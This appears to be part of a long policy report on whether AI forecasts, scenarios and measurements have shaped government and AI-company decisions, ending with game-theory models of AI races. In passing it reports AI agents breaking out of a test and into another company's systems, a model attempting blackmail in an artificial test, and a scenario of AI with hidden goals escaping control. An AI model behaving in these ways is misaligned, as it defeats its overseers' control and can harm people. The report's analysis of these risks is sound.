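In a reply the authors endorsed, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that no part of the work would still move at human speed if AI were better than people at all of it. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck, but thought much better researchers might need far fewer experiments.

Peter Johnson, a commenter, found a problem in one of the models behind the dates. In that model, progress accelerated so strongly that AI would arrive within a few years from almost any starting point. The authors admitted that they had built this part quickly and should have made its influence clearer. They said they had relied more on a second model, which the problem affected much less.

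The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the scenario's effects in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He called such work practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, because it helps them persuade investors that human-level AI is close. The scenario was meant to have the opposite effect, but investors can read a warning about powerful AI as a reason to invest in it. Marcus could be right about this even if the forecast is accurate.

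Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo had come to agree that human-level AI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That description of Kokotajlo's view was soon out of date. During 2025, his median date for AI that can take over coding slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. A later update moved both dates slightly earlier again.

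These revisions went in both directions, as a good forecaster's revisions should. But a leader who read the scenario in May 2025 would not know about them. An AI tool would have an advantage over an essay if it kept its estimates current and showed users what had changed.

Some of the *AI 2027* story has come close to what happened. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* cites Pentagon contracts with AI companies, a model whose hacking skills emerged from better coding, and a company's decision not to release that model to the public. But China has played a much smaller part than it does in the story. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that helped with the original forecasts, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it acknowledges that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. Its own forecast for superhuman coding moved only from 2032 to 2031.

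### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story. Axios' *First look* describes its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030.

The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. New chips would go to data centres with inspectors from several countries, and companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models. Separate data centres would serve customers in private, with hardware that made them very inefficient for training. If the agreement broke down, both sides could destroy the new data centres, so that neither could use them to race.

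Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what the authors recommend. The story can therefore expose gaps in the plan but can't show that a government would adopt it. He already regretted having almost nothing important happen until the deal with China. He now thinks strict rules at home would probably come first and make a deal easier.

He was encouraged when about 1,000 AI company employees later signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems during a test, which could explain the petition even if the essay had no influence. The United States and China have not agreed to a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending good policies even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

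### Two arguments for staying ahead

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had caused a similar stir in June 2024, and Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers that September. Aschenbrenner argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027, that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China, and that the US government would eventually run a project to build superintelligence. He also expected freely available models to fall behind, but Chinese companies have kept theirs within months of the best American ones.

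In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI. This is the most likely case of Aschenbrenner's essay influencing official advice, since it came five months after the essay and resembles what he expected. However, people had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years, and the commission already favoured a tough line on China. Congress has not created the programme, and private companies still control most advanced AI.

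Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a more direct attempt to change policy. In its first scenario, the US government tightens controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). By 2028, America leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the second scenario, the US government doesn't act, China nearly catches up, and authoritarian governments help set the rules for AI.

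Anthropic's scenarios always end well if its preferred policy is adopted and badly if it isn't. A fairer test would add a scenario in which America tightens controls and China catches up anyway, and another in which America leaves them unchanged and still leads. Anthropic gives reasons to doubt both, including an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. But it doesn't estimate how likely its own scenarios are, and it would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

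Congress was already moving in this direction when Anthropic published the scenarios in May 2026. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation. In April Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee about the theft of American AI in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. The scenarios can't have caused these earlier actions, but they may help keep up the pressure, especially in the Senate.

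### Measurements of AI progress

Trend reports have influenced policy less visibly. Besides the estimate at an 80% success rate mentioned earlier, METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months.

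The doubling rate matters a great deal for planning. The AI 2027 forecasters had assumed a doubling every 5.5 months and changed this to every 4 months in April 2026. Getting from 12 hours to 160 hours, roughly a month of human work, takes about 3.7 doublings, or nearly 21 months at the old rate and 15 at the new one. METR's measurements clearly changed these forecasters' beliefs, and British officials used them as evidence. The figure is less useful for predicting when AI could replace civil servants, because the tasks are mostly in software and failing half the time would still be unacceptable in many jobs.

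Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI models. *Powerful Predictions*, a blog post on the uses of forecasting, found Epoch's work in three policy documents: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a Dutch government strategy, and an official explanation of the EU's AI Act. The search was quick and done with an AI model's help, so it probably missed some documents. Epoch had also advised the British technology department and the European Commission's research centre.

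The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts from many countries who write it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit where Vance attacked excessive regulation, and the 2026 edition is among the sources for Britain's scenarios. The report gives officials a common set of facts, but it deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it is almost impossible to trace any decision to it.

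### Computing thresholds

Measurement has had its most concrete effect on rules that depend on how much computing a company uses to train a model. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

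A common estimate of the operations needed is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Data like Epoch's let lawmakers see roughly which models each threshold would cover. *Powerful Predictions* says Epoch's research may have informed the European threshold. If so, the data influenced where legislators set the threshold, but they had already decided to regulate for other reasons.

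A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below both thresholds. Regulators therefore need to update the number or measure more directly what a model can do.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. European law is harder to undo because changing it requires agreement among many governments and the European Parliament.

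### Britain's own scenarios

The British government has produced scenarios for its own staff. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and departments, drew up a first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It identified five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that would be most useful.

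An updated set of scenarios came out on 15 June 2026. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work and has hidden goals it picked up in training. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), departments should check whether a plan still works in each scenario, look for changes that would help in several, and decide what to monitor to see which scenario is developing.

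The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which avoids false precision but makes difficult decisions harder. If a retraining programme for office workers would work in four scenarios but fail in Take-Off, a department can't tell whether to redesign it without some idea of how likely Take-Off is. The exercise is most useful for finding cheap changes that help in every scenario.

The Government Office for Science says departments have widely used its first set of scenarios, which is in regular demand. That is better evidence of use than most scenarios have, though it comes from the office that wrote them. The office's foreword says that departments tested policies against the scenarios, but not what they changed as a result. A department could show what changed by recording its plan before and after each exercise.

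### The American measures of June 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, testified that it had three priorities for AI policy: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology (summarised in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*). Early government access to new models was not among them, but it was official policy five months later.

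An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. These actions gave companies good reason to think they needed the government's consent to release their most advanced models.

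The most important event between January and June was probably Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. FutureSearch reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access, so that they could fix their software first. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in the following month than in all of 2025.

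The timing suggests that these skills were a major cause of the order. Early access makes sense as a response because it lets officials look for dangerous hacking abilities before criminals or foreign governments get the model. Congress was also worried about these abilities, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI security on 4 June (transcribed by Tech Policy Press).

The action against Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the administration since February, when it refused to drop some limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. A judge blocked the designation as likely retaliation. Officials might have treated another company more gently in June. OpenAI's case supports both explanations. The government was also concerned about OpenAI, despite their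 good relationship, but it made a request of OpenAI and used legal force against Anthropic. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check its reasons.

The models' cyber skills were probably the main reason for the early-access order and one of at least two reasons for the action against Anthropic. Nobody has shown that a scenario or forecast contributed to either.

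### Forecasts and demonstrations

The table gives the highest level of influence on governments that the evidence supports reasonably well.

| Work or event | Highest level | Evidence of anything more |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Read and mentioned by Vance | He didn't rule out a pause |
| *Situational Awareness* | Read by people close to government | A similar official recommendation five months later |
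| Anthropic's 2028 scenarios | None clear | Congress already favoured the policies |
| METR's task lengths | Cited as evidence by British officials | None clear |
| Epoch's data | Cited by three governments or official bodies | Possibly helped set the EU threshold |
| International AI Safety Report | Cited as evidence by British officials | None clear |
| Britain's scenarios | Used to test policies | Any changes to the policies are unknown |
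| Mythos Preview's hacking skills | Probably acted on | Some of the June measures may have had other causes |

Biden's order was largely a precaution against models more dangerous than any that existed in 2023, and Trump cancelled it. After Mythos, Trump's own administration wanted to examine models before release. Party politics explains part of the difference, since presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders. Still, a demonstration persuaded an administration that had shown little interest in predictions of the same danger.

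Congress followed a similar pattern. Moran warned about AI doing its own research in June 2025. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, he and Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy.

A demonstration doesn't always lead to action. Members of Congress already knew in 2025 that Claude had attempted blackmail, but it did so in an artificial test that put nobody at risk. Mythos found real flaws in software that governments and businesses use every day, and the obvious response was to fix the flaws and restrict the model. Leaders also acted on the budget and epidemic forecasts described earlier when they faced an urgent decision and had something they could do.

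Waiting for a demonstration works only if the first serious example is survivable and leaves time to respond. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, which was enough time to fix many flaws. An AI system that could escape human control might give no such warning. A year before Mythos appeared, AI 2027 described models that learn to hack as a side effect of learning to code. A government that doubted the prediction could still have used that year to decide who would test such a model, who would get it first, and what legal power it would need to delay a release.

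## Do AI company leaders lack information or the incentive to act on it?

AI company leaders see what their models can do months before the public does, so they don't have to wait for a demonstration like Mythos. Better analysis could change what they do if they still misjudge the risks, but it would make little difference if they understand the risks and race anyway.

### Two explanations

On one view, AI company leaders lack information. They make quick decisions about systems nobody fully understands, and even a well-placed company can misread its own position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In the second, Anthropic added that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it happened. A company can't choose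 a safe pace of development if it learns only afterwards how fast it was moving. On this view, most leaders want to avoid a disaster, and tools that spotted changes earlier or suggested overlooked options would help them.

The opposing argument is that leaders already know more than anyone who might advise them, and that competition determines how they use that knowledge. They have unreleased models, private test results and the staff who build the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. A chief executive with those obligations has strong reasons to keep releasing models.

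If leaders mainly lack information, new evidence should change their decisions even if competitors and laws stay the same. If the main problem is incentives, their decisions should change when competitors act or the rules change, even without new evidence. These explanations are hard to separate in practice because a competitor's new model changes incentives and is also evidence about what AI can do.

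### Warnings and promises

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept training larger models. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and he incorporated his own AI company the same month.

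These leaders knew about the danger and kept going, which favours the incentives view. But a signature doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is, since a leader who put the chance at 1% could sincerely sign. A leader may also believe the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this belief in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

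An incentive to race can rest on a factual belief, such as the belief that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk, and analysis might change that belief. However, Amodei has a large personal interest in concluding that Anthropic lowers the risk, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic for comparison.

Leaders have also said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Such a promise doesn't require a leader to slow down while the others keep going. It came closer to being tested in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday. Once one had spoken, the others probably found it easier to agree or more embarrassing to stay silent,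 since four companies are unlikely to have changed their minds about the risk on the same day.

The agreement that followed was much weaker than a slowdown. Later that month, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Audits and oversight may make development safer, but they don't set its pace. Anthropic released its next top models in November.

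### Why the companies rewrote their safety rules

A scaling policy specifies what safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases more capable models. Analysis should have a good chance of influencing decisions here, because the company decides in advance what it will do if tests reveal a danger.

A company's safety policy has made it act on evidence about risk at least once, though the company could still change the policy's requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, as its policy required. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards, so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders.

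Other companies made their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

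This has some logic. Suppose one company's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 3%. A second might raise it only to 3.2%, because attackers already have most of the help they need. The second company's safeguards would then prevent a tenth as much harm as the first company's would have, at the same cost. A reasoning tool could help OpenAI check whether the danger had changed, but OpenAI would have a commercial reason to prefer one answer. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the freedom to respond to rivals, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has used that freedom.

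The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise in its original 2023 policy not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that governments had done less than it had hoped. The third reason it gave, and the only one of the three that involves a lack of information, was that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

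Anthropic weakened its promise between 2023 and 2026, even as the evidence that AI could help with weapons and hacking grew stronger. If evidence of danger had been the main influence, the promise should have become stricter. Anthropic could reply that it had also learned that stopping on its own would achieve less than it once thought. That is a reasonable claim, but a company that wanted to keep going would also make it.

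Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from tougher recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner reports that Anthropic says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has acted on at least one of its plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to build an automated system that finds ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished in October, nearly three months early, but the goal didn't require it to hold back a model.

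### A threshold that depends on a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can understand or control the process. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of overall progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In that case, AI's contribution must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

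Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, not observe it. This avoids a long delay, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it, and the next model may be well under way.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the documentation for its newest model, dated the day before the announcement, it said that this model didn't seem to have met the threshold on its own. That is compatible with the announcement, which was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

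This is an unusually clear case of a forecast triggering a rule inside an AI company. But Anthropic set the threshold, made the forecast and decided whether the threshold had been met. In the British budget system, by contrast, the chancellor sets the target and an independent office makes the forecast. Anthropic also hasn't said publicly which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

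Zinner found no separate announcement of the forecast in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed it in a document for investors, and American law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors. If that is why Anthropic disclosed it there, the company made the forecast public because of a legal duty, and its safety policy alone had not been enough.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

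METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had been examining the same question with unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

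METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the index, as Lorica (2026) also explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Method | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
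|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

These figures can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the doubling threshold, so the question required judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the secret version.

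Most of the evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could remove non-public information and removed most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore know that a stronger case exists but can't examine it.

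The secrecy affected how close to the threshold Anthropic appeared. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's best estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

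The episode supports the claim that companies know more than outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended AI 2027 against its critics, expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. The acceleration is much easier to see in the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report. If governments are the ones missing the facts, disclosure may help them more than a forecasting program limited to public data.

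But having the data was not enough for Anthropic either. METR says that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One problem was its use of a staff survey that, in METR's view, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

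Cotra's calculation shows how far staff impressions can be from overall progress. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to provide half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, the work has to increase ninefold, the square of three. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, because the easy discoveries run out faster. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. A leader could badly overestimate how fast the company was moving by relying on staff impressions, or underestimate it by looking only at released models.

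So leaders do lack some knowledge, but mostly about how to interpret their companies' private data. An AI tool could help only if the company gave it access to that data. A general forecasting service would have less information than the people it was advising.

### The delay of November 2026

By 30 November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

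The order of events fits the information view. The company concluded that its research was accelerating dangerously, an outside evaluator largely agreed, and within three weeks the company slowed down, even though Mowshowitz had read its October prospectus as saying that it would not slow down alone. Someone who held a strict version of the incentives view, in which no company gives up any competitive advantage until its rivals do, would not have expected this.

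Other influences had changed too. The big AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace in September, so Anthropic had some reason to hope that others would follow. Anthropic had finished selling its shares eleven days earlier. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

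Amodei says Anthropic's actions show that it believes in the principles he wants in law. These include embedded evaluators, who would work inside companies with access like an employee's, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

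A delay of a month or two is also a small sacrifice for a leading company. A better test will come if the safety concerns remain in the spring and no competitor has slowed down.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not punish the decision. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, since buyers may have concluded that a company able to wait was well ahead. Shareholders also have little power to overrule Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and that a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

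But formal control may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. A board that wanted to delay a model against the wishes of staff could face the same threat.

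### Forecasters who advise the companies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says its work has informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies. If so, forecasts have already reached some of the leaders who matter most. But the institute's chief executive says he can't share many of the details, so outsiders can't compare a policy before and after the advice.

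The institute's public research shows what such advice might look like. In a study it published in July 2025, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if companies also protected their models well and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders. A company could use these forecasts to decide which safeguards were worth adopting. Most of the experts thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030, but a test suggested that one model already had.

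A critic replied that the companies had weak policies or ignored them for profit, and would probably have behaved the same without the institute. The critic also suspected that the advice had made the policies worse, because superforecasters think extinction unlikely. The chief executive answered that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

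Neither side has shown what the companies would have done without the advice. The critic's claim that companies ignore their own policies is too broad, since Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025. But companies have also rewritten rules that became inconvenient, so a forecast can shape a policy's wording without changing what the company eventually does. A dated policy draft, with the company's explanation of what it changed and why, would be better evidence than private meetings.

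### Tools aimed at the incentives themselves

In response to the claim that incentives decide what leaders do, Forethought argues that everyone involved would sometimes accept an agreement if they could trust the others to keep it. Besides the negotiation software described earlier, it proposes AI inspectors that could check compliance without leaking secrets. A leader who races only out of fear that rivals will race would then have less reason to do so. Forethought also suggests that very reliable systems could enforce parts of a treaty.

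This is a better answer than offering leaders another forecast, and it fits what they say about themselves. It would not help with a leader who wants to win regardless of what the others do. Forethought also warns that such tools could help a small group keep power, or let someone make a threat they could not later withdraw.

Nobody has yet tested these tools on competing AI companies, so the case for them rests on argument. The Habermas Machine experiments are a poor guide to how such companies would respond, because the participants lost nothing if somebody broke the agreement.

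METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a practical test, although people did the inspecting rather than AI. An outsider saw closely guarded data and published a conclusion without revealing most of it, as a verification system would have to do. But METR's estimate was too imprecise to enforce a limit on how much AI speeds up progress. Suppose two companies agreed that AI should not raise their progress above 1.5 times the old rate. METR's main estimate was 1.9, but its confidence interval started at 1.5, and some ways of analysing the data gave 1.1. A company accused of breaking the limit could point to those lower figures. An AI inspector might keep secrets better than a person, but it would have the same difficulty measuring progress. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity.

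Companies would also need permission to make such a deal, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Inspectors also need access that a company can't end when the results become awkward. METR got access because Anthropic agreed to it. Under Amodei's proposal, the law would guarantee access for embedded evaluators, so this way of changing companies' incentives depends on persuading legislators first.

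## Can better information make a race more dangerous?

Rival companies could learn a lot about one another from AI inspectors and forecasting tools. Unlike a lone decision-maker, who can ignore unhelpful information, competitors respond to what they learn and then to each other's responses. In the best-known model of an AI race, developers may take bigger risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' abilities.

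### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every level equally likely. It then chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

Score = capability − safety

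The team with the highest score wins, and the risk of disaster then depends only on that team's safety. If its safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

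Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, and both teams choose complete safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it now has a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so both keep complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

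If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. It has only a 20% chance of facing a weaker rival, so it will probably lose and has little reason to make its AI safe. Stronger teams are more careful. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk is 33%.

When everyone's capability is public, the gap between the teams matters most. Suppose their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.7, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. It would take that gamble, because it values a rival's victory at zero and so prefers even a small chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. The weaker team could then win only by making disaster certain, so it gives up, and the leader wins with a 70% risk of disaster. With a gap of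 1 or more, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. The average risk of disaster is 42%.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI companies can't forget what they know, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Which is safer depends on the circumstances. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. As µ grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than evenly matched pairs, so making capabilities public becomes more dangerous relative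 to keeping them private. With lower enmity, making them public can be safer.

Extra competitors can matter more than information. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 60% even if the teams have no information.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of this model but drop the rule that the highest score always wins. Their two competitors are states, and the chance that one of them wins is:

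Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.3, a state has a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 10. A lead helps less when m is low, so cutting corners to gain one is less tempting.

Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their precautions if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, publicity is riskier than secrecy only if m, a parameter that is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. Below that, luck matters so much that even close rivals gain little by cutting precautions.

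Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did, and the United States rushed to catch up. They suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented this race. But by their own figures, most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four missiles. The United States had 40 at the time and more than 1,000 by 1965. The Soviet satellite Sputnik is a better example of news about a rival's position speeding up a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but changed course after Sputnik's launch in October 1957.

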